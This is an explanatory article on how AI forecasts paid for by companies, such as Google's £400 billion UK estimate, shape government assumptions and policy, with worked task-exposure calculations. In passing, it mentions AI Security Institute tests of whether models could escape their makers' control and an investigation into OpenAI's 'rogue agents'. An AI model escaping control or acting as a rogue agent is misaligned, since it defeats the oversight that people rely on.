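# Sponsor-Funded AI Forecasts and Government Assumptions About AI Risk

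## What is a sponsor-funded AI forecast, and how can it change a government's view of risk?

A sponsor-funded AI forecast is a prediction about artificial intelligence made or paid for by a party that stands to gain from how other people receive it. Some of these predictions end up in government plans. One official claim is that AI could add £400 billion to the British economy by 2030. On 26 October 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, told Parliament that this figure came from a 2023 report that Google commissioned and the consultancy Public First produced. Narayan's written answer, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), did not withdraw the figure, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report*.

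That number is about money, but governments also have to decide how dangerous AI is and how soon it could cause harm. Sponsor-funded forecasts can affect those decisions, sometimes without mentioning danger.

### Impacts, capabilities and dangers

The £400 billion is an impact forecast, a prediction of AI's effect on output, productivity, jobs or public spending. A capability forecast is a prediction of what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, and need not involve money. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publishes dates for a milestone it calls the Automated Coder. A company building general-purpose AI reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The definition is useful because it ties the vague idea of AI that can program to a choice that a company would or would not make. In the group's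 *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group brought its dates forward again that November, in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

A risk assumption is what a government's plans take for granted about how soon, how likely or how severe a danger is. Often nobody writes it down. For example, a ministry could assume for years that no AI system will break into a company's network unaided before 2030, without noticing, simply by leaving its cyber defence budget unchanged. Sometimes officials do state their assumptions. *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (Aldane, 2026) reports that the UK's Government Office for Science produced five AI scenarios in July 2026 so that policymakers could test their plans against more than one plausible future. A forecaster can supply a date or a probability,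 but the government decides whether to plan on it, whoever paid for the forecast.

### The forms sponsorship takes

Commissioned reports are the easiest form to recognise. Public First wrote one for Google, and Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, wrote *What will AI look like in 2030?* for Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Epoch AI predicted that by 2030 AI would write complex scientific software from plain-language instructions, help mathematicians turn sketches of proofs into formal ones, and answer open-ended questions about biology protocols. A notice on the report attributes all its conclusions to the authors, not to Google DeepMind. In *Funders*, Epoch AI also lists editorial independence over publishable work among the things it looks for in a client.

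A company can also publish forecasts under its own name, or cite a commissioned figure in its own policy papers. The foreword of Google's *Unlocking the UK's AI Potential* contains the £400 billion figure, next to a remark that AI is at a "critical juncture of policymaking".

An executive's public prediction takes even less work to produce, and usually comes with no method that anyone could inspect. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* tracks several such predictions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, put AGI "as soon as 10 years" away in autumn 2024 and probably three to five years away by January 2025. In June 2026 he said, "We're only a few years out now."

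Sponsors can also fund the tests that forecasts draw on. A benchmark is a standard set of problems for scoring AI systems, and forecasters extend benchmark scores into the future. OpenAI paid Epoch to write 300 problems for a benchmark called FrontierMath. OpenAI owns those problems and can see the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch withholds, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. FrontierMath is among the benchmarks in the mathematics part of Epoch's 2030 report, so that forecast, which Google DeepMind paid for, includes evidence funded by its rival OpenAI.

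Philanthropic grants are in some ways less prone to conflicts of interest. Epoch AI's largest donor is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna launched and have mostly funded. Epoch lists grants from Coefficient Giving totaling about $47.8 million since June 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch also invests part of its own funds in a diversified portfolio that includes semiconductor and AI stocks, so the forecaster has a stake as well as the funder.

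Free access to AI models can also create a conflict of interest. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, takes no money from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens" (tokens are the units in which companies meter the use of their models). In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, named free access as one reason the group is "not immune from conflicting incentives". Her other example was that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies. METR has since ruled out donations from employees of the leading developers, but it still uses the free tokens, and it is hard to see how it could test expensive models at scale without them.

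### What the sponsors stand to gain

A company that sells AI benefits when people expect AI to be worth a lot. It may also want something from the government. Google's UK head, Debbie Weinstein, said that the benefits "will not come automatically" and that realising them would take "a comprehensive AI opportunity agenda" (ITPro, *Google says UK needs policy step change to embrace its AI potential*). The forecast was part of the case for that agenda. The sponsor of a benchmark benefits differently, because good scores help attract attention and investment, as The Decoder observed in its coverage of FrontierMath. An executive who predicts a short timeline is telling investors that the product will soon be worth far more.

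Philanthropists are a harder case because they can have an interest in a forecast without seeking a profit. Coefficient Giving began funding work on AI risk about ten years ago because it thought that even a low probability of AI mattering enormously justified the attention. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that those early bets "have aged really well". He may be right, but when a foundation has spent heavily on the premise that AI could be very dangerous, its reputation depends on that premise, and a forecast of rapid progress strengthens the case for its next grant.

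Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The couple moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling it, according to a New York Times article that *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes. Moskovitz also says that AI is moving too fast and that Anthropic should slow down, which an investor trying to raise the share price would not usually say.

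More of the field's money may soon come from AI shares. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the company's November 2026 IPO price. Smith calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic executives, to which Berger replied, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that the budget for independent scrutiny of AI now rises and falls with the value of the companies being scrutinised. That is a fair worry about incentives, though the article offers no case of a grantee softening a finding.

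### Two routes to a risk assumption

An impact forecast can change how much danger a government accepts, even though it contains no information about danger, because it increases the benefits that caution appears to give up. Suppose ministers are considering a rule that makes companies test their models before release. Let *B* be the forecast benefit of AI, *s* the share of that benefit the rule would delay or lose, *D* the damage from a serious accident, and *r* the amount by which the rule lowers the probability of that accident. The rule is worth having when *rD* is greater than *sB*, or equivalently when *r* exceeds *sB/D*.

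In an invented example, *B* is £400 billion, *s* is 5% and *D* is £1 trillion, so the rule has to cut the chance of the accident by more than 2 percentage points. If *B* is instead £200 billion, the threshold is 1 point. Ministers who think the rule would cut the chance by 1.5 points would reject it under the larger forecast and adopt it under the smaller one, even though their evidence about the accident is the same.

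Few cabinets make this calculation on paper, but a fear of missing out can have a similar political effect. In later research, Google warned that Britain would realise only half of the £400 billion unless more people took up AI. This turned the forecast gain into a possible loss, as in Morningstar's headline *UK Risks Missing £200 Billion AI Boost, Google Warns*. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that the British government has reason not to antagonise AI companies too much, because they can expand or withdraw an industry that ministers hope will help a struggling economy. Officials in that position may drift towards the milder of two plausible premises about danger simply because planning on the harsher one looks so expensive.

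A capability forecast affects when a government has to start preparing. If a dangerous capability will arrive at time *T*, and a safeguard against it takes *L* years to build, work has to start by *T* − *L*. For a government that treats the Automated Coder as the marker for some danger and needs two years to prepare, Kokotajlo's revision moves the latest starting date from late 2027 to mid-2026, only months after the update came out. Even that date is too late, because a government that works back from an accurate median will still be late half the time. A careful planner would want the date by which the forecaster gives the capability, say, a one-in-ten chance, and public predictions by executives almost never include that date.

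### Two meanings of "optimistic"

People may call an AI forecast optimistic because it predicts large benefits or because it predicts fast progress. The 80,000 Hours article means fast progress when it calls technology executives "too optimistic" about AGI. Someone who fears AGI would not consider a forecast of its early arrival good news.

Epoch's 2030 report was bullish about what AI would be able to do in science but restrained about the effects. Epoch predicted productivity gains of 10–20% within tasks, and expected few if any of the drugs approved for sale by 2030 to have benefited from AI tools. The report, which an AI developer paid for, underestimated progress in mathematics. Epoch thought that AI might soon serve as a research assistant, and left open when it would produce results on its own. By October 2026, OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions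 or progress on 372 problems (*OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, Retraction Watch, October 2026).

Predictions of fast AI progress can help a company raise money while also causing alarm. In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown in AI development, provided that its global peers agreed and someone could enforce it. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or hyping its products as so good that they are bad. The accusation is hard to test because a company could publish the same blog post whether or not it was sincere.

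Alarm about AI can prompt a government to act. In May 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, asked the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic why they had signed a declaration comparing AI's risks to those of pandemics and nuclear war. According to TIME, he also got each of them to agree that a government task force could test their latest models before release.

### The AI safety institutes

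That task force became the first of the AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI and advise on its dangers. The UK's institute dates from November 2023 and is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *About* describes it as a research organisation inside government that exists to inform governments about the risks of advanced AI. Its staff check whether models could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack, or could escape their makers' control. By its own count, it has tested more than 30 models. In spring 2026 it found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had become much quicker at a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI belongs to an international network with similar bodies in Australia,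 Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore and the United States, according to its *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### Why governments use outside numbers at all

A test of that kind shows what a model can do today. To plan, a government also needs to estimate what models will do in two or five years, and the companies hold much of the information for that estimate. They have the models, including unreleased ones, and they know how quickly their own research is going. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that AISI has no legal power to make them share any of this and relies on their goodwill. Early on, the British government asked for the models' weights, the underlying numbers that make a model work. The companies refused, and the government dropped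 the request. According to TIME, officials concluded that staying on good terms with the companies mattered more than winning the argument.

Governments are also short of AI expertise. AISI has hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, on lower salaries than the private sector offers, but Berger says that government institutes have struggled to keep staff. Governments fill the gap partly by paying outsiders. Epoch lists the EU AI Office and the UK's technology department among its clients, and METR receives money from AISI and the EU AI Office.

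None of this makes industry input improper. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) call some of it "both inevitable and desirable" and reserve the term regulatory capture for cases where company influence produces a policy against the public interest.

A funder's interest is a reason to check a number, but it does not show that the number is false. Because Google paid for the £400 billion estimate, a reader has reason to check the consultants' assumptions first, such as how many firms would adopt AI. Epoch faced the same problem when OpenAI announced a score on the benchmark it had paid for. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI had reported the score accurately, but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run the model on problems whose solutions OpenAI had never seen.

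## How is a forecast of AI's economic impact calculated?

Most forecasts of what AI will add to an economy are the result of one short multiplication, whoever pays for them. Economists call the method a task-exposure model because it starts from the tasks that make up people's jobs and estimates how many AI could speed up or take over. Public First used a version of it for Google, and the British government used another for its own, much lower estimate of £55–140 billion, which Narayan gave Parliament in the same answer as the £400 billion.

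### The task-exposure model

For each sector of the economy, the forecaster needs the share of work tasks exposed to AI (*E*), the average saving on an exposed task (*S*) and the adoption rate (*A*), which is the share of firms or workers assumed to use AI in a given year. The forecaster multiplies the three, weights the result by the sector's share of the economy (*w*), and adds up the sectors:

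gain = sum over all sectors of (*w* × *E* × *S* × *A*)

In an invented economy, finance, software and professional services make up a quarter of output. AI can help with 60% of the tasks in those sectors and 20% of the tasks everywhere else. Where AI helps, it saves 30% of the cost, and half of all firms use it. Those three sectors contribute 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 2.25%. The rest of the economy contributes 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5, which is also 2.25%, so productivity rises by 4.5%. Because these figures are multiplied together, a forecaster who overestimates the share of tasks AI can help with, the cost saving and the adoption rate by 25% each gets nearly double the right answer.

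Hulten's theorem, a 1978 result, justifies adding up sectors like this. It implies that a 10% saving on an activity that makes up 2% of the economy raises overall productivity by about 0.2%. The theorem works best for small improvements. The model built on it counts only cost savings on existing tasks, so it leaves out new products and faster scientific research.

The multiplication gives the gain in total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Many forecasters then convert it to a gain in labour productivity, or output per worker, which rises further because firms invest more when returns are higher. The consultancy BCG multiplies the TFP gain by about 1.75, according to its *AI Productivity Model Methodology Note*. That would turn the invented 4.5% gain into almost 8% under the same assumptions about AI.

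### Public First's estimate for Google

Public First's *Google's Impact in the UK 2023* (2023) describes the method behind the £400 billion near its end. The consultants started with O*NET, an American database that describes about 800 occupations through some 17,000 work tasks. They had a language model rate how likely AI was to at least halve the time each task takes. They weighted the tasks by importance, frequency and relevance to each occupation to estimate the share of each occupation that AI could automate. They grouped the occupations using American employment and wage figures, and matched them to British occupations using their own conversion table. Finally, they assumed that generative AI would take 10 to 20 years to have its full effect, as earlier general-purpose technologies had.

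These steps produce an exposure figure, not a saving. Under a strict 50% cut-off, a task that AI shortens by 45% isn't counted, while one it shortens by 50% counts as much as one it eliminates. To convert exposure into pounds, the consultants must also have assumed an average saving, an adoption rate for 2030 and a baseline for the economy. They published none of these, so nobody could recompute the £400 billion figure from the published steps. When the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked Narayan to publish the underlying analysis, Narayan replied that it was already publicly available, according to UK Parliament.

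The 10-to-20-year range alone could change the forecast for 2030 threefold. Suppose AI's effect follows a symmetrical S-curve that starts at 1% of its full size in 2022 and ends at 99%. By 2030, 94% of the effect has arrived if the rise takes ten years, but only 29% if it takes twenty.

In a later model for Microsoft, Public First assumed a 20-year roll-out starting in 2022 and put the gain at £550 billion by 2035. Adding five years to the roll-out lowered that figure by more than £150 billion. With the S-curve above, the same delay lowers it by about £175 billion, so the curve is probably close to the one Public First used. The curve also implies a gain of only about £200 billion in 2030, half of Public First's earlier estimate for Google. This reconstruction is rough, and the Microsoft model used new task ratings, but the gap suggests that Public First assumed a faster roll-out, a bigger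 eventual effect, or both in its Google estimate.

Public First also estimated that generative AI could save the average British worker over 100 hours a year, which suggests the same conclusion. That is about 6% of a 1,600-hour working year, and 6% of the economy the government expects in 2030 is less than £200 billion. But the two estimates may refer to different years, and Public First did not say how they relate.

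Google was more careful with the £400 billion figure than many people who later repeated it. Google's *Unlocking the AI-powered opportunity in the UK* (2023) forecasts that amount only "under the right conditions". It is also a gross figure. HRreview's *AI to boost UK economy by £400bn says Google report* noted that it does not account for the impact on some jobs and businesses.

### Language models as raters

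*The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce*, a 2024 paper from the Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, used GPT-4 to sort nearly 20,000 tasks by what AI can do, on the grounds that having human experts go through them all would be "intractable". The researchers argued that the model had learned from so much text that its answers worked like the wisdom of a crowd. Critics loudly objected that asking a language model what AI can do is circular.

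They also checked some of the results against one experiment on similar work. The method estimated time savings of 24.7% for management analysts and 19.5% for project management specialists, very close to what the experiment had measured. This check is useful, but it covers only two office jobs, so it provides little evidence about the estimates for nurses or prison officers.

*Tony Blair Institute comes under scrutiny for AI study* (2024), an article on the trade site Consultancy.uk, collected the objections. Emily Bender, of the University of Washington, compared the method to shaking a Magic 8 Ball and writing down the answers. The article itself compared it to asking a management consultant whether a company needs help. Neither comparison is quite right. A Magic 8 Ball's errors are random, so they would largely cancel out over 17,000 tasks, leaving an error of less than half a percentage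 point in the total. A language model, unlike a management consultant, earns no fee for a favourable answer.

The main problem is consistent bias, because averaging the ratings won't remove it. If a model slightly overestimates AI, perhaps because it was trained on a lot of enthusiastic writing about AI, all 17,000 of its ratings will be too high. Researchers could check for this bias by timing people on a few hundred randomly chosen tasks, with and without AI, and comparing the results with the ratings.

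According to the same article, the journalist Aaron Bastani identified the institute's largest donor as Larry Ellison, executive chair of Oracle, which provides data centres. The article also repeated a claim that Ellison had given more than $100 million. Oracle could well profit from the public investment in AI that the study recommended. But donating to a think tank is different from paying for a particular report, and there is no evidence here that Ellison paid for this one.

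### The British government's estimate

The government took its productivity figures from economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, rather than rating tasks itself. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) explain the figures in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*. They set the saving at 30%, the average of the three most precisely measured effects in experiments on workers. They put exposure at 50–80% of tasks in sectors such as finance and software, and at roughly 10–30% in farming, mining and construction.

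The forecast counts a firm as an AI adopter only if it uses AI in its core business functions, so an office where people sometimes draft emails with a chatbot does not qualify. It projects that 30% of British firms will qualify by 2034 if AI spreads as electricity did, and about 60% if it spreads as mobile phones did. Britain had no comparable data on current use, so the forecast estimates the starting point from the country's digital infrastructure, skills and mix of industries. The result is an extra 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year.

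Even the top of that range is based on language models no better than those of 2023, with extra software built around them. That looks very cautious by late 2026. The OECD's exposure ratings come from a paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, so the official estimate also relies partly on work from an AI company.

The UK government's *AI Skills Boost* (2026), an explainer for a training programme, converts these growth rates into pounds in five steps. In the table, *A*₀ is adoption in 2024, *A*₁₀ is adoption in 2034, *x* is the number of years after 2024 and *g* is the extra annual productivity growth.

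| Step | Equation | Medium scenario, 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Adoption in year *x* | *A*ₓ = *A*₀ × (*A*₁₀ / *A*₀)^(*x*/10) | 5% × (47% / 5%)^(6/10) = 19.2% |
| 2. Adoption adjustment | *A*ₓ / *A*₁₀ | 19.2% / 47% = 40.8% |
| 3. Ten-year productivity gain | (1 + *g*)^10 − 1 | (1 + 0.97%)^10 − 1 = 10.1% |
| 4. Gain reached by year *x* | step 3 × step 2 | 10.1% × 40.8% = 4.1% |
| 5. Extra GVA in year *x* | step 4 × baseline GVA | 4.1% × £2,840bn = £117bn |

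The baseline comes from growth forecasts by the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official forecaster. Narayan rounds the £117 billion to a central estimate of £120 billion. The same calculation gives £55 billion for the slow scenario (30% adoption and 0.39 points of growth) and £141 billion for the rapid one (60% and 1.27 points), matching the published range.

That openness also makes the flaws easy to find. The OECD economists assumed an S-shaped spread, but the government assumes adoption grows at a constant rate of about 25% a year, which pushes more of the gain past 2030. The second step errs in the other direction by counting a tenth of AI's ten-year gain in 2024, before any new firm has adopted it. BCG avoids this by subtracting the starting level of adoption. If the government did the same, its £117 billion estimate would fall to about £97 billion.

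### Acemoglu's low estimate, and the replies

The best-known low forecast is from 2024, when Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won a Nobel prize later that year, used the same kind of model for the United States. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024) lists the main inputs: AI could affect 19.9% of tasks, the average saving was 27%, and labour made up 57% of the cost of the affected tasks. The 27% is the average of two experiments, one in a call centre and one on professional writing.

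Acemoglu then estimated that only about a quarter of the exposed tasks would be worth the cost of handing to AI within ten years, a filter that Public First's published steps do not include. That left 4.6% of all tasks, the figure he gave in Fortune (2024). Multiplying 4.6% by 27% and by 0.57 gives 0.71%, the ceiling on the ten-year gain in TFP that Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quoted from the first version of the paper. A later version of the paper lowered the ceiling to 0.66%.

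Acemoglu thought the true figure would be lower still, because the early experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have clear right answers. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) argues from this that if firms automate the easy tasks first, returns should shrink as AI moves on to harder ones. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, gave the estimate as roughly 0.55%, so Acemoglu had barely changed it by June 2026.

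MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives the 2024 forecast as a 1.1–1.6% rise in GDP over ten years. The same percentage of Britain's 2030 baseline would be £31–45 billion, below even the government's slow scenario.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that Acemoglu's paper claimed to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but left out the most important channels. More computing-intensive research, for example, could double productivity growth. This is a fair criticism of every task-exposure model, including those with large estimates. The £400 billion and £117 billion estimates would both be far too low if AI began making scientific discoveries on a large scale.

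Other researchers kept the formula and changed the inputs. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) raised the average gain per task from 27% to 175%, to allow for better models, and got a 20% rise in productivity over a decade. That is 28 times Acemoglu's first result. The larger gain per task multiplies the answer by 6.5, and leaving out Acemoglu's filter multiplies it by more than four. The 175% is also not a valid input, because Hulten's theorem, as Acemoglu used it, requires a cost saving, and no task can become more than 100% cheaper. A worker who produces 175% more per hour spends 64% less time on each task, and with 64% in the formula the answer is about 7%.

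Anthropic made its own estimate in January 2026, using data on how people use Claude. *AI Economics* (2026) reports the estimate as 1.8 percentage points of productivity growth a year, or 0.7 to 1.2 once the analysts allowed for failed tasks and new bottlenecks. Anthropic also left out the filter, reasoning that people who already use Claude for a task must have decided it is worth it. That reasoning makes sense for those users, but applies less well to people who have tried Claude and gone back to doing the work themselves.

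Evidence since 2024 leans against the lowest forecasts. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas originally found no sign of AI in economy-wide statistics. Imas changed that conclusion in March 2026 after a large upward revision to the data, but warned that the question was not settled.

### Which assumption matters most?

Because the government published its equations, readers can change one input at a time and see how the forecast changes. The table starts from the medium scenario and treats the gain as proportional to the saving and to adoption, as the model does. The savings of 14% and 56% are the results that Filippucci and colleagues cite for customer service and coding.

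| Change to the medium scenario | Extra GVA in 2030 |
|---|---|
| No change | £117bn |
| Saving per task is 14%, not 30% | £55bn |
| Saving per task is 56% | £219bn |
| Adoption reaches 30% in 2034, not 47% | £90bn |
| Adoption reaches 60% in 2034 | £136bn |
| Adoption rises to 47% in a straight line | £185bn |
| Adoption reaches 47% by 2030 | £288bn |
| Baseline GVA is 5% larger | £123bn |

The forecast depends most on how many firms use AI in 2030, and then on the saving per task. The final level of adoption matters much less than the path to it. Assuming that adoption follows a straight line instead of a curve adds almost £70 billion. Forecasters can estimate savings from experiments, but they have to estimate the speed of adoption, which matters more, by analogy with electricity and mobile phones.

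Raising adoption to 60% in only the first two steps lowers the result to £107 billion, as if wider use of AI made the country poorer. The growth rate in the third step assumes 47% adoption, so it has to change too.

### Why £400 billion and £117 billion?

The £400 billion is about 14% of the baseline for 2030. Reaching that figure with the OECD's figures for savings and exposure would require about 65% of British firms to be using AI in their core business by 2030, compared with 19% in the government's medium scenario. Even if the entire ten-year gain from the rapid scenario arrived four years early, it would be £382 billion, short of £400 billion.

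If Public First assumed that AI produces a larger saving of 50% on every exposed task, the minimum required by its rating, then adoption of about 39% would be enough. The consultants may have combined faster adoption with bigger savings, or counted more tasks as exposed. Outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed because the inputs are missing.

Or the two figures might measure different things. Public First estimated "value", while the government estimated GVA, and these can differ a lot. For example, elsewhere in its report for Google, Public First worked out what people would have to be paid to give up Google Search, a benefit that GVA does not include. The AI figure looks closer to ordinary output, since Public First built it from jobs and wages, but the report does not define it.

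Public First's £400 billion is probably the gain in a single year rather than a running total. Public First equated it with annual growth of 2.6%. Six years of such growth adds 16.7%, which is £400 billion on an economy of £2.4 trillion, about the size of Britain's. That calculation only works if the £400 billion is a single year's gain. The distinction matters because the government's medium scenario adds up to about £420 billion over the years 2025 to 2030, so the two estimates would almost agree if Public First had meant a total. Stan was therefore right to compare the £400 billion directly with the government's figure and conclude that the estimates disagree.

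BCG's 2026 estimate for Britain, £400 billion to £1 trillion, is a cumulative total over ten years, so it needs converting before it can be compared with annual figures. BCG assumes that the share of firms using AI will rise from 8% to about 76%, as internet adoption did. It draws on its own work deploying AI for clients. BCG calls its estimates conservative, but where a single source gave a range of productivity gains, it used the upper limit. It also warns that the result is not a GDP forecast.

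On the same ten-year basis, the government's medium scenario comes to about £1.3 trillion if the economy keeps growing at its forecast rate, which is more than BCG's highest estimate of £1 trillion. Comparing BCG's £1 trillion directly with the government's £120 billion would wrongly make BCG look eight times as optimistic.

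## How have company-commissioned figures entered national AI strategies?

Public First's £400 billion estimate entered British policy through an outside adviser. In 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, asked the technology investor Matt Clifford to write a plan for making the most of AI. Clifford used the estimate in his plan, which Kyle presented to Parliament in January 2025. Over the next 14 months the government repeated the figure in announcements without mentioning that Google had paid for the estimate. New Zealand's AI strategy used a figure from Microsoft in much the same way.

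By November 2025 British ministers also had a much lower estimate of their own, and for months the government used both.

### From Google's report to the Action Plan

In a July 2023 report, Public First originally claimed that generative AI, which produces text, images or code, "could create over £400 billion in value" for Britain by 2030. In the foreword, Debbie Weinstein of Google credited the sum to "AI-powered innovation" in general. Google repeated that phrase in its blog post about the report and added "under the right conditions".

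According to a note in the report, Google supplied no extra data, "nor does it endorse any estimates made in the report". Yet Weinstein's foreword promotes the £400 billion estimate as "not just a big number" and as potential that could benefit everyone in the country. The note is some evidence that the consultants did their own calculations, but it also means that Google could use the estimate without having to defend it.

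In the report, Google also asked the government for a National Skills Service, more public spending on research, a public cloud-computing service for researchers, and "Innovation Impact Assessments" to ensure that regulation supported innovation. IET's *AI could boost the British economy by 400bn by 2030, Google says* adds that the forecast included £200 billion in extra revenue for public services. Clifford did not use this figure. To raise that much from a £400 billion gain, the state would have to collect half of every extra pound, and British taxes normally take a little over a third, though the £200 billion may be a total over several years.

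Clifford wrote in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) that AI adoption "could grow the UK economy by an additional £400 billion by 2030". His version covered all AI rather than only generative AI, gave the figure as £400 billion instead of "over £400 billion", and omitted Google's qualifier, "under the right conditions". The most important change was from "value" to growth in the economy. Public First never defined "value", whereas statisticians measure the size of the economy every quarter, so Clifford's claim was firmer than Public First's. He did keep "could", and the rest of the passage is about obstacles that might stop businesses from adopting AI.

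The footnote to that sentence cites Public First's "Google's Impact in the UK 2023" but dates it to 2024, a year late. Google's name appears only as the subject of the research, so readers could easily assume that Public First studied Google on its own initiative.

Other industry figures in the plan are harder to trace than the Google figure, whose footnote leads to a report. Clifford wrote that AI assistants could free up to 20% of an employee's time, and that AI could cut the time professional firms need to produce documents by 20–80%. He cited only "Business leader interviews, August 2024" for both figures, without naming the interviewees or their companies.

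Clifford was stricter about estimates of Britain's AI skills gap, which the plan describes as "imprecise and outdated". He asked the government to work out an up-to-date figure before training more specialists. The plan gives no such warning about the £400 billion figure, although it was already 18 months old and nobody outside Public First could recalculate it.

By this point it was also unclear whether the £400 billion figure was Clifford's or the government's. The government's website labels the plan an independent report, so ministers could have described the figure as Clifford's claim. But they published the plan as a command paper, a document that ministers formally present to Parliament, and Kyle wrote in the foreword that the government had to be as ambitious as the plan's recommendations. Other officials then treated the figure as the government's own.

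### How Google dropped out of the citation

In June 2025 the UK government's technology department began a partnership with 11 companies, including Google, to train 7.5 million workers in AI skills. The announcement, *Tech giants join government to kick off plans*, quotes Weinstein, identified as a Google executive, on unlocking "a £400 billion economic boost". It also quotes Shaheen Sayed of the consultancy Accenture as saying that generative AI could double Britain's long-term growth rate over 15 years. The announcement gives no source for either claim.

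Weinstein also mentioned AI Works, a study that Google and Public First had released in April. In *Unlocking the £200 Billion AI Opportunity*, Stanton (2025) summarised it for Public First, writing that Britain could gain "up to £400 billion in annual economic growth" and that half of this depended on getting the workforce to use AI. The original figure was "over £400 billion", so Public First had turned a minimum into a maximum. Stanton presumably meant that yearly output would be £400 billion higher, since the literal reading is that AI would make the economy grow by an extra 14% or so every year. This interpretation supports reading the 2023 estimate as one year's gain.

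For AI Works, researchers gave teachers, union members and employees of small businesses a few hours of practical training, which doubled or tripled their daily use of AI. By the summer of 2025, Google had helped produce both the forecast and the evidence that training would help achieve it, and had agreed to supply some of the courses. The courses are free, which is useful to the government. But Google sells AI, so it benefits whenever more people use AI at work, even if the country gains far less than £400 billion.

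Ministers had other estimates to choose from. In July 2025 a Treasury minister, Lord Livermore, gave the House of Lords an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could add up to 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity "if we embrace it fully and safely", according to *Business* (2025), Parallel Parliament's copy of the parliamentary record. If the full gain came in each of the five years to 2030, output in 2030 would be about £220 billion higher, little more than half of £400 billion.

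Skills England, the government body responsible for skills training in England, used the larger number in October 2025. It announced three tools for employers in the UK government's *Help for UK businesses to fill £400bn AI skills gap*, which put AI's potential at "up to £400 billion by 2030" and cited the government's own Action Plan as the source. Readers had to find the sentence in the plan and follow its footnote to learn of Google's role.

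The headline is also misleading, because "£400bn AI skills gap" implies that better skills would deliver the entire gain, while Google's own study tied only half of it to the workforce. Katie O'Donovan, Google's director of public affairs, was more careful in the same release, mentioning only a productivity boost "worth billions".

By March 2026, the UK government's *AI apprenticeship to close digital skills gap holding back millions of workers* was promoting a new apprenticeship with the line "AI has the potential to add £400 billion to the economy by 2030", without citing a source. Its summary also predicts 3.9 million jobs directly involving AI by 2030, while its main text gives the same number for 2035. Officials probably copied figures from older documents without checking them. This explanation fits the evidence better than a wish to hide Google's role.

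### A second official figure

On 17 November 2025, 19 days after Skills England announced its tools, Baroness Lloyd of Effra gave the Lords a lower estimate. She said in an answer recorded by UK Parliament that AI adoption could add £55–140 billion to the economy in 2030, a range the technology department had worked out from the OECD's research. The government therefore had this estimate at least 11 months before Narayan gave it to Ben Spencer.

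Skills England kept using the old figure. The old and new figures overlapped most visibly on 28 January 2026, when the UK government raised its training target from 7.5 million workers to 10 million. In the main announcement, *Free AI training for all, as government and industry programme expands*, officials put the potential gain at "up to £140 billion in annual economic output". On the same page, Maureen Costello of Google Cloud put it at "over £400 billion", and Sue Duke of LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, put it at "more than £400 billion".

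Phil Smith, the chair of Skills England, also used the higher figure that day, writing in a UK government blog post that a lack of skills was holding the country back from "AI's potential to add £400 billion to the economy by 2030". Skills England had helped the technology department develop the training programme, but the two bodies published different numbers.

In its explainer, the UK government separately estimated what the training would achieve, which neither of these numbers measures. It assumed that training would raise each worker's output by 1%. With 10 million workers each producing about £77,000 a year, the gain is a little over £7.5 billion a year. Officials called this estimate highly uncertain too, but it is the relevant figure for judging whether the training is worthwhile, and it is less than 2% of the figure Smith used.

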